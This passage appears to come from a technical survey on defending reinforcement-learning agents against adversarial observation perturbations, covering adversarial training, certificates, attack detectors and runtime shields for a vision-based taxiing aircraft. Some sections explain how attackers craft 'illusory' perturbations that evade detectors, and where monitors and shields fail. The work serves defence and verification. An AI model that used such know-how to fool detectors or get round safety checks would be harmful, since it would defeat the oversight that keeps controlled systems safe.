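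The policy in the last row needs memory because the agent has to count its moves. From any starting state, two of the three possible move counts lead to a state where staying is rewarded. This policy does better than the coin flip from every starting state, even though the observations give the agent no information.

Memory helps more when the adversary can show only states near the true one, because earlier observations and actions then rule out some possible states. One existing defence tracks all states that fit the agent's history, picks the action with the best worst-case value over that set, and uses worst-case values as training targets. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested these parts separately in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. On a small grid, the worst-case targets added a smaller gain than the cautious choice of actions.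 Training on data collected under attack, but with ordinary targets, did about as well as standard Q-learning. This suggests that most of the robustness comes from choosing actions cautiously when the agent is in use.

### Keeping actions similar across nearby observations

Adversarial training, a method borrowed from image classification, attacks the agent during training so that it learns from altered observations. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Attacking half of the training steps cut the return Hopper earned when not under attack from 3,168 to 174.

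They had more success with a penalty based on their bound for the state-adversarial MDP, by which a policy that acts similarly in neighbouring states can lose little. Training then goes as follows:

1. Run the agent and record the states it visits.
2. For each recorded state s, search B(s) for the false state at which the policy's actions differ most from its actions at s.
3. Multiply this difference by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary training loss.
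4. Adjust the network to reduce the total, then repeat.

For robots, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If a motor command is normally distributed and an altered observation shifts its mean by half a standard deviation, the divergence is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. The total variation distance in the bound is then at most √(0.125/2) = 0.25.

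The search in step 2 can use gradients with added random noise, which is fast but may miss the worst false state. Alternatively, convex relaxation computes an upper bound on the difference over all of B(s).

With this penalty, the Pong agent won 21–0 under the kind of attack that had made the unprotected agent lose 0–21. For the robots, the penalty's effect on returns without an attack varied. In tests from 2021, it raised HalfCheetah's lowest return under attack from −660 to 3,028 but lowered its return without an attack from 7,117 to 3,632. Hopper's returns rose in both cases, from 636 to 1,076 under attack and from 3,167 to 3,705 without one. If the penalty's weight is too large, the agent hardly responds to its observations at all.

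### Training against a learned attacker

Smoothing the network does not correct a policy that relies on the reported state being true. The agent that crossed a grid using a table still walked into traps, even though it had no network. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the agent and an attacker alternately, freezing one while the other learned. The agent learned to earn reward despite the attacker, and the attacker learned to reduce that reward. The agent faces a POMDP when the attacker is frozen, so they also tested agents with an LSTM.

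On Ant, the lowest average return under six types of attack was −872 for an ordinary agent and 33 after alternating training. Adding an LSTM to alternating training raised it to 716, and adding the penalty as well raised it to 3,765. The penalty alone gave 2,511. An LSTM without robust training did not reliably help, since it raised Ant's lowest return to −513 but lowered HalfCheetah's from −660 to −886.

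Alternating training resembles the repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go and has the same weakness. The agent learns to handle the attackers it has faced, but this does not prove that it can handle a new one.

### What certificates promise

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of harm. The simplest kind covers one action at a time. Zhang and colleagues proved that changing every pixel by up to one brightness step could not alter any of their protected Pong agent's actions in the test runs, so it could not alter the score. In the game RoadRunner, they could certify only 47.5% of the actions.

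A certificate for individual actions may not guarantee anything about the total reward, because one uncertified action can lead the agent into states that nobody has checked. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) avoids this by certifying the whole episode. The agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number it observes. The attacker decides at each step how much to change the observation, but the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the episode cannot exceed a budget B.

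The proof has to deal with an attacker who adapts to what has happened so far. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst case, such an attacker can do no more harm than one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. The problem then reduces to comparing two normal distributions whose means differ by B. If the agent reaches a chosen reward with probability p without an attack, it reaches that reward under attack with probability at least

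Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.99, the guarantee is 91% if B = σ, 63% if B = 2σ and 25% if B = 3σ.

The result requires no assumptions about the environment or the policy and holds even if the agent sees only part of the state. For Pong and a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average scores were higher than undefended agents' scores under a practical attack. But p comes from test runs, so the guarantee has a statistical margin of error. The agent also has to perform well with noisy observations in the first place.

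Small changes to images also use up a budget for the whole episode quickly. Changing each of an observation's 28,224 brightness values by one step requires a budget of 0.66. Doing so in 1,000 observations requires about 21, and B = σ would then mean adding noise with a standard deviation of 21 to brightness values that range from 0 to 1. The certificate for individual actions covers this attack in Pong. Policy smoothing is more useful against an attacker who makes large changes at a few critical moments.

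Other methods certify different quantities. *CROP* (2021) gives lower bounds on the average return or on a chosen percentile of it, and *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average total reward directly. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends this to a measure that penalises variable returns as well as low ones. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large attack budgets. Too much caution lowered them again, because an overly cautious agent collects little reward even without an attack.

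### Recent benchmark results

The scores from 2020 and 2021 are out of date, partly because attacks have improved. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) retrained agents with several methods and tested them with six attacks. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, an agent trained with the 2020 penalty scored 3,356 against the learned attacker from 2021 but 997 against a 2022 attack. The 2022 attack learns which way to push the agent's actions, then computes an altered observation that pushes them that way.

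The table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest average under any of the six attacks.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Against the strongest attacker | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Action penalty from 2020 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
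| WocaR, which estimates worst-case values | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO, the new method | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO has the highest return under attack on all four robots, but it still loses between a third and two-thirds of its normal return. Attackers found these losses with limited effort, so the figures do not guarantee a minimum return under attack.

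Designers who can't retrain a policy can try to clean its observations instead. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested such defences on a simulated moon lander and a simple motorway simulator, in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. Among the lander agents that performed well before the attack, the worst hit fell to 59% of its score without an attack or defence. Averaging the last three observations raised this to 75%.

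Some defences did more harm than the attacks. One lander agent scored 0.79 under attack without a defence and −2.02 with a detector that replaced suspicious observations with older ones. Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong, but in their own figures it cut one motorway agent's score from 1.00 to about 0.54, even though the attacks had barely affected that agent.

The inputs had only 8 or 25 numbers, so the results may not apply to images. In the test pipeline, the attack came before the defence and targeted only the policy, so an attacker who takes the defence into account might do more damage.

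### Does robustness have to cost performance?

Agents trained against the strongest attacker earned 32 to 72% less reward than ordinary agents when there was no attack. However, Li and colleagues argue that in many tasks an agent can become robust without giving up normal performance.

If the allowed alterations never change which action is best, a policy that picks the best action in every state of the ordinary MDP also acts optimally under attack. For example, when braking is best in the true state, it is also best in every false state the adversary can show, so the policy still brakes. In principle, there is then no trade-off between performance with and without an attacker. The three-state example violates this condition because the adversary can make a state where moving is best look like one where staying is best.

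Trained networks fall short because training makes small improvements until none of them helps, and it can stop at a policy that is far from optimal. Li and colleagues found that ordinary training tends to stop at policies that perform well but are fragile. Training against the strongest attacker adds many stopping points where the policy is robust but earns little reward. Even in a toy problem with two states, about a third of the starting policies led to a poor final policy.

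BARPO trains the agent against a weaker attacker, which looks for the false state that changes the agent's actions most, even if another false state would do more harm. It also mixes in ordinary training. On HalfCheetah, BARPO scored 4,837 without an attack and 3,181 under attack, compared with 1,412 and 1,079 for training against the strongest attacker. Since both scores were higher, robustness did not require most of the performance loss seen with the older method.

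This does not show that the remaining losses are avoidable. In robot control, the best motor command usually varies a little from one state to the next, so the condition holds only approximately. The trade-off is inherent when the adversary can make states that need different actions look the same and the agent has no other information to tell them apart. In other cases, the evidence suggests that the training methods cause it.

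*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the attacker, but adjusts the limit to the situation. If the attacker completely corrupts the observations while an agent is crossing a narrow bridge, no amount of training will help, but the agent could recover from the same attack on open ground. A fixed limit on the attack is therefore likely to be too strict in some places and too loose in others.

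Their rule keeps part of the reward within reach. Let Q be the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst the best achievable under the worst attack. An attack is acceptable in training if a policy adapted to it can still earn at least

Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst)

For Q = 10, Q_worst = −2 and α = 0.3, the agent must still be able to earn 1.6. In large problems, a second network estimates how strong the attack can be at each step. Schott and colleagues report that agents trained with intermediate values of α resisted attacks of many strengths, kept their normal performance and did better than agents trained with a fixed limit. However, a real attacker has no reason to leave the task solvable. If the only route leads over the bridge, the system needs a better sensor or a way to stop.

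### Detecting an attack

A designer can try to detect the attack and switch to a safe fallback instead of making the policy withstand every alteration. Crude alterations often produce sequences of observations that are inconsistent with the system's normal dynamics. For example, if a pole appears to swing left after a push to the right, a model of those dynamics can flag the observation.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector of this kind on four simulated control tasks. The detector raised a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes and detected almost all standard attacks that made large alterations. Policy smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61% at a small attack budget, but by only 15% at a budget four times as large. For alternating training, the improvements were 10% and 8%. Detection is therefore most useful against large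 alterations, since robust training helps less against them.

Even a good detector may raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If one episode in 1,000 is under attack and the detector catches every attack, a false-alarm rate of 3% still produces about 30 false alarms for each real one. The fallback's drawbacks must be small enough to accept that often.

An attacker can also avoid detection by giving the agent false but consistent observations. In the tiger problem, an attacker could make every sound seem to come from the opposite side. The tiger is equally likely to be on either side, so every sequence of sounds remains as likely as before. No test on the sounds can reveal the attack, yet the agent opens the tiger's door 97% of the time. Replacing the first two sounds with growls from the same wrong side is easier to detect over many rounds, because two genuine sounds agree only 74.5%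 of the time.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack perfectly illusory if the agent's observations and actions have the same probabilities as without an attack. Let P be their distribution without an attack and P' their distribution under attack. If a detector has a false-alarm rate f and misses a share m of attacks, then

f ln(f/(1 − m)) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/m) ≤ KL(P‖P')

If the divergence on the right is 0, the detector must raise the alarm equally often with and without an attack, no matter how much computing power it has.

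In the paper's example, an episode starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reverses these frequencies, which gives a divergence of about 0.23 per episode. A detector then needs at least 12 episodes to reduce both error rates to 5%. But if the attacker always disguises A as B and disguises B as A only half the time, the agent still sees A in a third of episodes, so the attack is undetectable. It deceives the agent in two-thirds of episodes instead of all of them.

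For longer tasks, the attacker picks a false starting state and then simulates what the agent would observe from there, given the agent's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers that allow a small divergence to do more harm. The detector rarely caught these attacks. Ten people watched videos of two of the tasks and were about as likely to find normal runs suspicious as runs under one of these attacks, though ten people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

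The argument assumes that the attacker controls everything the agent could check and can simulate the environment well, and that the agent receives no trustworthy reward signal while in use. In the tiger problem, an agent that received a loss of 100 would soon have evidence that its observations were false. A second sensor that the attacker can't reach would also expose the deception, which is why Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the hardware and the observation channels as well as the software.

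### Small changes and physical objects

This research arguably addresses mostly the wrong threat. It usually limits the size of the numerical change an attacker can make, while tape on a lidar sensor or a pattern projected onto a car changes some of the input drastically. In policy smoothing, turning a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white in a single image uses a budget of 10. To guarantee success even half the time, with p = 0.99, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 4.3 to pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would obscure the image.

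The set of false states, B(s), need not be limited to small changes. Zhang and colleagues allow any set that suits the task, so a designer can include images with stickers, readings from a covered sensor or positions within a satellite receiver's margin of error. The definition of worst-case value and the method of alternating training still apply, but the noise-based certificates do not. Failing a test with small changes is still informative, because a policy that fails it will also fail under any larger set that includes those changes.

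This reply works for altered observations that someone has thought to include. It doesn't help with the humanoid that lay on the ground and made its opponent fall, since the opponent's observations were accurate. It also doesn't help when the true state is unlike anything in training, because the agent may not have learned how to act in that state, even if it observes it perfectly.

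## Finite-state models that replace perception with an error table

A certificate against altered observations limits the harm from certain changes to a network's input, but it doesn't measure how often the whole system will fail in ordinary use. Finite-state theory addresses that question with a model checker, a program that computes the probability that a finite model of a system ever reaches a bad state. But a camera and a neural network don't fit into such a model, because the camera can produce more images than anyone could list and the network may have millions of parameters.

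Verification researchers avoid modelling the camera and the neural network by replacing both with a table that gives the probability of each state estimate for each true state. This is possible because the controller receives only the network's estimate, never the image. The table serves as the observation function Z(o|s) of a POMDP, with the network's output as the observation. Filling it in requires labelled images but no knowledge of how the network works.

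### Steering an aircraft along a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

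The researchers divided the distance into five classes and the heading into three, which gives 15 states plus a failure state. They then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its outputs. The table shows the counts for the heading, with each count's share of its row in brackets.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
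| Straight (class 0) | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left (class 1) | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Right (class 2) | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

Engineers call such a table a confusion matrix. The network is much better at recognising a left heading than a right one, which Păsăreanu and colleagues think may be due to the camera's position. A second table covers the distance from the centre line. When the aircraft is on the line, the network places it there 84.2% of the time, to the right 14.8% and to the left 1%.

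Each step of the model then has three parts:

1. The tables give a random estimate of distance and heading that depends on the true state.
2. The controller uses the estimate to choose between going straight, turning left and turning right. If the estimate is "centred, heading left", for example, it turns right.
3. A simple model of the aircraft's movement gives the next true state.

The controller is fixed, so the model is a Markov chain, which contains no choices, only a probability for each move from one state to another.

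When the aircraft is centred and heading straight, the controller wrongly turns right with probability 0.266. Of this, 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256 comes from the estimate "centred, heading left", and 0.010 comes from estimates that place the aircraft left of the line with a straight or left heading. The turn leaves the aircraft right of the line and heading right. A second right turn, which then has probability 0.037, takes the heading past the limit. The probability of failing within two moves is therefore about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1%. Mistaken left turns add almost nothing, because the network rarely misclassifies a left heading. The probability of failing within three moves is about 2.6%.

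A model checker does the same calculation over longer periods. Checking one of the safety conditions over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. A larger network wouldn't slow the checker down, because it uses only the network's error table.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a guard that rejects images the network probably misreads. It checks neuron activity in the network's last layers against rules that the researchers had extracted from earlier examples of large errors. About 82% of the images pass, and on these the network reads a straight heading correctly 72.7% of the time, up from 67.5% without the guard. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. The guard lowered the computed probability of failure and almost never caused the system to abort. With a limit of ten images, the probability of rejecting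 all ten is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. But this figure assumes the images are independent. Ten images taken in quick succession show the same taxiway in the same light, so if the guard rejects one, it may well reject the rest.

### What the table takes for granted

Two of the assumptions behind the computed probability concern how the researchers build the table. The grid must group states so that the network's error rates are about the same everywhere within a class. For example, an aircraft exactly on the line and one 1.5 metres to the side share a row of the distance table, so the error rates should be similar for both. The images used to build the table must also be representative of what the camera will see in each state.

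A further assumption is that the distribution of images stays the same over time. An attacker who covers part of the lens or shines a light into it breaks this assumption by changing the images without moving the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft is centred and heading straight, and the attacker makes the network report "centred, heading left" twice in a row. The controller turns right both times, and the aircraft fails on the second move. The Markov chain gives a 1% probability of failure within two moves, but under this attack failure is certain. As with the two false sounds in the tiger problem, the calculation is correct, but the error rates it uses no longer apply.

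The chain also draws a new estimate at every step, so errors at successive steps are independent given the true state. The probability of misreading a straight heading as left five times in a row is therefore 0.304^5, or about 0.3%. If a long shadow on the taxiway causes the error, however, the network may repeat it at every step until the shadow ends. The average error rate could be the same in both cases, but a persistent error is much more likely to steer the aircraft off the taxiway.

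Even without shadows or attackers, the entries are estimates. The network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the table gives this error a probability of 0, but the true rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program to calculate how such uncertainty affects the probability of failure, but it couldn't analyze more than four steps within two hours. To reach four steps, they had to leave out the errors that never occurred in their data, though on a smaller problem this hardly changed the result.

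### Separate tables for light and dark

A single table averages over all the conditions in the data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the taxiing images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet identified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and heading straight, it classified the state correctly in 964 bright images and misclassified the heading as left in 44. In the dark images, it classified the state correctly in 499 and misclassified the heading as left in 621.

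Watson and colleagues made an error table for each lighting condition and defined a scenario as 20 steps under one condition. They then calculated the highest probability of failure over two scenarios among all starting distributions that give the aircraft at least a 90% chance of being centred and straight.

| Light during the 40 steps | Worst-case probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
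| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| single table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table models an aircraft in light that changes at random from one step to the next. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark.

To combine scenarios, Watson and colleagues summarise each one by a matrix A and a list b. A contains the probability of getting from each starting state to each end state without failing, and b the probability of failing from each starting state. Two scenarios in sequence then have the failure probabilities

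b₁ + A₁b₂

The aircraft can fail in the first scenario, or survive it and fail in the second, which starts where the first ended. Computing the summaries took about 80 seconds, and evaluating any sequence of light and dark then took little more than a matrix multiplication.

A more general rule still gives a bound when the order of scenarios isn't known in advance. The designer looks for a condition on the aircraft's possible positions that guarantees a failure probability of at most ε in every scenario and still holds afterwards if the aircraft has not failed. The probability of failing in k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, whatever their order. For bright and dark scenarios, Watson and colleagues found such a condition with ε = 0.306, so the bound for five scenarios is 84%. They warn that the bound isn't tight and that their simplified models make the absolute figures unreliable,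 so the comparison between light and dark is more informative than either number.

Scenarios relax the assumption of a fixed distribution by letting conditions change, but only between conditions for which someone has collected images. There is no error table for a taxiway in fog, or for one with a laser pointed at the camera.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Other methods replace each entry in the table with an interval. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle but brakes only when its network detects the obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculated a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin.

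The confidence interval for each bin accounts for the limited number of images but not for the coarseness of the grid, because it describes the average over the bin. In one test by Cleaveland and colleagues, the true detection rate follows a smooth curve that falls from 62% at 30 metres to 50% at 35 metres and 38% at 40 metres. They therefore fit a curve to all the data, use it to estimate how much the rate changes within each bin, and widen the interval by that amount on both sides.

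Suppose a bin from 30 to 40 metres contains 100 images and the network detects the obstacle in 50 of them. The 95% confidence interval is 0.40 to 0.60, and widening it by 0.245 on each side gives 0.15 to 0.85. With bins one metre wide, the rate changes by only 0.025 around 35 metres, but each bin has about ten images. Five detections in ten give an interval of 0.19 to 0.81, or 0.16 to 0.84 after widening. This is almost as wide as before because each bin has too few images, so a narrower interval requires more data.

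In this test, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The range calculated from the widened intervals contained the measured probability of avoiding a collision at every bin width. Without widening, the range contained it only when the bins were very narrow. The proof assumes that the fitted curve doesn't understate how much the detection rate changes within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues say this assumption largely held in their case studies, but it could fail for a network that misses obstacles at one particular distance, for instance because of a reflection.

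*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on whether the intervals still apply in a new environment. It uses labelled data from that environment to calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. An engineer can therefore test the assumption of a fixed distribution before deployment.

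They recommend summarising the result by the median over all states, because a few states with little data would otherwise dominate it. But the median can be high even when almost half the states have drifted outside their intervals. If the network has become unreliable only near the edge of the taxiway, the median may not change, even though errors there are the most dangerous. The check also can't detect an attack that begins after the data were collected.

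### A shield that tracks a range of beliefs

A model checker can show before deployment that a system is likely to fail, whereas a shield intervenes while the system is running. The shield sits between the controller and the machine and blocks any action that is unsafe according to a model. Most shields assume that the true state is known. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) adapts them to an agent that has only a network's estimates of the state.

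They start from an ordinary shield that lists the allowed actions for each true state, and from an error table whose entries are intervals. The result is an interval POMDP, in which the movement probabilities are known exactly but the observation probabilities are known only to lie within limits. Each table that fits the intervals leads to a different belief, so the agent must track a set of beliefs. The new shield allows an action only if, under every belief in the set, the probability that the ordinary shield would allow it is at least a threshold β.

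Scarbro and Mangal illustrate this with two states that never change. The agent's belief in state 1 is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives an observation that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in state 1 is lowest if the old belief and the observation's probability in state 1 are as small as possible and its probability in state 2 is as large as possible:

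(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538

It is highest at the opposite ends of the intervals:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1 and β is 0.6. The shield blocks the action because the belief could be as low as 0.538. An agent that used the middle of each interval would calculate a single belief of 0.727 and take the action. If the same observation arrives again, the lowest possible belief rises to 0.671, and the shield allows the action.

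With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, because its number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal replace it with an envelope, a simpler set that contains it and is defined by only the lowest and highest possible probability of each state. The envelope may include beliefs that no table in the intervals could produce, so the shield may block safe actions. However, it doesn't allow any action that the exact set would rule out.

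### What the shield guarantees

The guarantee applies if the true error table lies inside the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal calculate the intervals from labelled images so that this holds with a chosen confidence λ. Because all the intervals must contain their true entries at once, each must be wider than it would be on its own. With 16 states and 16 possible observations there are 256 entries, so an overall confidence of 95% requires about 99.98% for each.

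Now let C be a set of safe states. Suppose that whenever the agent is in C and takes an action that the ordinary shield allows, it stays in C with a probability of at least γ. (This γ has nothing to do with discounting.) The new shield ensures that each action is one the ordinary shield would allow with a probability of at least β. The agent therefore stays in C for one more step with a probability of at least βγ. Multiplying this over H steps gives

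Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H

In the taxiing model γ is 1, so only β matters. A threshold of β = 0.95 guarantees safety over 20 steps with a probability of only 0.95^20, or about 36%. With β = 0.90, the guarantee falls to 12%. To guarantee 95% over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.997, and the shield would then block most actions unless perception was very accurate.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the agent is at the threshold at every step and that every action the ordinary shield would forbid leads to failure. In simulation, the agent did much better than the guarantee. The share of taxiing runs that ended without failure was 74.5% with β = 0.90 and 66% with β = 0.95, although the stricter threshold has the higher guarantee. The drop may be due to chance, since each figure comes from 200 runs.

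### Results on the taxiway

In these tests, a controller trained by reinforcement learning proposed each action, and the shield replaced a blocked action with a random allowed one. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action. In the setting Scarbro and Mangal call uniform perception, each run used an error table drawn at random from within the intervals. The results table shows the percentage of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely. Each shield used the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

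| What the shield tracks | Uniform perception: failed / stuck / safe | Adversarial perception: failed / stuck / safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Envelope of beliefs | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 27 / 34.5 / 38.5 |
| 500 sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 34.5 / 22 / 43.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 37.5 / 14 / 48.5 |
| Current observation only | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 |
| Which states are possible | 9 / 91 / 0 | 3.5 / 96.5 / 0 |

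The last two shields rarely failed because they stopped nearly every run. One uses no information from earlier steps. The other, an earlier design by Carr and colleagues, tracks which states are possible but not how likely they are, so a state with a probability of 0.01% can block an action just as one with 49% can.

Under uniform perception, the envelope had ten percentage points fewer failures than a single belief. Part of this difference could come from runs that got stuck before they could fail, but among the runs that didn't get stuck, the envelope still failed less often (32% against 42%). Its advantage is less secure than it looks, though, because Scarbro and Mangal picked each shield's best threshold from the same runs they report. In an additional test with intervals of different widths, the best results under adversarial perception were failure rates of 27% for the envelope and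 29.5% for a single belief, which almost never got stuck.

The choice of shield also depends on how dangerous it is for a run to get stuck. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and wait for help, so an operator might accept many stops to avoid one accident. If stopping is dangerous, the single-belief shield looks better. At a threshold of 0.90, it finished 63% of the runs safely under uniform perception, though 36% failed. No shield made this aircraft safe, because the network's estimates are too poor and a shield, as Scarbro and Mangal write, "cannot recover information that the sensor channel never supplied".

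They also compared the envelope with a conformal shield. Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers that includes the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The shield blocks any action that would be unsafe in at least one state in the set. This comparison used a simulated version of the taxiing data, so its results aren't comparable with those above. Under uniform perception, the conformal shield with a 99.5% rate failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. With a 95% rate, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs.

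The conformal shield uses only the current image, which helps explain why it must either block almost everything or allow too much. Its guarantee is also an average over the states in the calibration data. Suppose 92% of those images show an aircraft near the centre line and 8% show one near the edge, and the prediction sets include the true state 99% of the time near the centre line but only 50% of the time near the edge. Average coverage is then about 95%, but it falls to 50% when an aircraft drifts to the edge. An error table with a separate row for each state avoids this problem, because its entries don't depend on how often the controller visits each state.

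### How far the method scales

The envelope was practical for the taxiing model, which has 16 states including failure, and for a 50-state grid with obstacles. It was too slow for an 82-state pole-balancing task and for a 344-state task in which a vehicle has to manage its fuel. After every observation, the shield must solve two optimisation problems for each state, one for the lowest possible probability and one for the highest, and these problems grow with the number of states. In the taxiing model, one decision took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with about 9 microseconds for a single belief.

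Sampling 500 beliefs instead of calculating the envelope was feasible on all four tasks. But the samples can miss the worst belief, so this version has no guarantee. On the fuel task, it had no failures under uniform perception because it got stuck in every run.

The extra work isn't always useful. In the pole-balancing task, each observation almost identifies the state, and every shield that could run kept the pole up in at least 97% of runs. The envelope helps most when observations are ambiguous and the model is small. Observations in driving are ambiguous enough, but the model is large, with 10^80 states even on the crude grid for 20 road users.

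### What "adversarial" perception covers

In these results, "adversarial" refers only to the choice of error rates. Scarbro and Mangal used a search program to find rates that made the agent fail as often as possible, within the intervals learned from ordinary images. The program did not alter images, and it chose one table for the whole run, so it could not time errors for dangerous moments.

The search was also small: for the taxiing task, the program tried 100 tables and judged each on five runs, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 30% from one of 40%. With the envelope and a threshold of 0.85, the agent even failed less often under adversarial perception (35% of runs) than under uniform perception (43.5%). The program searched for tables that defeat the envelope and reused them for the other shields, so the results don't show how those shields would do against a table chosen to defeat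 them.

The proof covers more than the test does because the envelope allows the error rates to change at every step, as long as they stay inside the intervals. An attacker who can alter the camera image may push the rates outside those intervals. For example, with 7,035 images, the 95% confidence interval for the rate at which the network reads a straight heading correctly is about 0.66 to 0.69, but an attacker who makes it misread every such image lowers that rate to 0.

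A designer could widen the intervals to allow for attacks. In the two-state example, suppose an attacker can replace one in ten observations, chosen at random. The intervals for the observation then become 0.63 to 0.91 in state 1 and 0.18 to 0.46 in state 2, and the lowest possible belief in state 1 drops from 0.538 to 0.477. If the attacker can replace every observation, both intervals run from 0 to 1, and the new belief can be anything. The shield then allows only actions that are safe in both states, and if there are none, the machine has to stop.

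## When results proved on finite, fully observed models carry over

A shield or an error table describes one machine, whose states someone has listed. Many theorems are more ambitious. They cover every finite MDP or every optimal policy, and researchers use them to reason about agents that play Go, drive cars or write software. Such theorems often make four assumptions that don't hold for these agents:

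- There are finitely many states.
- The agent knows which state it is in.
- The agent's policy is exactly optimal.
- Nobody tampers with the agent's observations.

When a theorem's assumption fails, its conclusion may be false, or it may still be true but need a different proof. Which is the case depends on the theorem as well as the assumption.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

Under mild technical conditions, value iteration still converges with infinitely many states, because each sweep multiplies the largest error in the values by at most the discount factor γ. But the number of samples needed to fill a table grows in proportion to the number of states, so no finite number of samples is guaranteed to be enough when there are infinitely many states.

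If the agent doesn't know the current state, an optimal policy over beliefs still exists, but a planner is no longer guaranteed to find it quickly.

Theorems about which action an agent takes may fail when its policy is slightly suboptimal, even though theorems about how much reward it earns usually still hold. Suppose stopping is worth 10 and continuing is worth 10.01. An optimal agent continues, but an agent within 0.05 of the optimum may do either. A prediction about behaviour is reliable only if the best action is better than every alternative by more than the agent's error.

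An adversary who tampers with sensor readings can change even basic conclusions. In the three-state example, for instance, no memoryless policy was best from every state.

### The case for finite models

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, argue that finite MDPs can describe real agents fairly accurately. If an agent keeps learning while in use, the state can include the contents of its memory. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, the states can be its beliefs, rounded to a finite set. If the agent doesn't know the rules of its environment, the model can contain a copy of every environment the agent considers possible, with the agent uncertain which copy it is in.

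All of this is correct, but a finite state space can still be enormous. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 39 billion possible memory contents. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their constructions need "an extravagant number of states", but argue that an agent will never reach most of them and that one can estimate a fixed policy's safety by running the agent many times in a sandbox.

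Even an unrealistic small model can refute a general claim. A single counterexample with four states disproves a claim about all agents of some kind, however large the others are. But a positive result about small models doesn't establish the same result for large ones unless something connects the two.

### Merging states that behave alike

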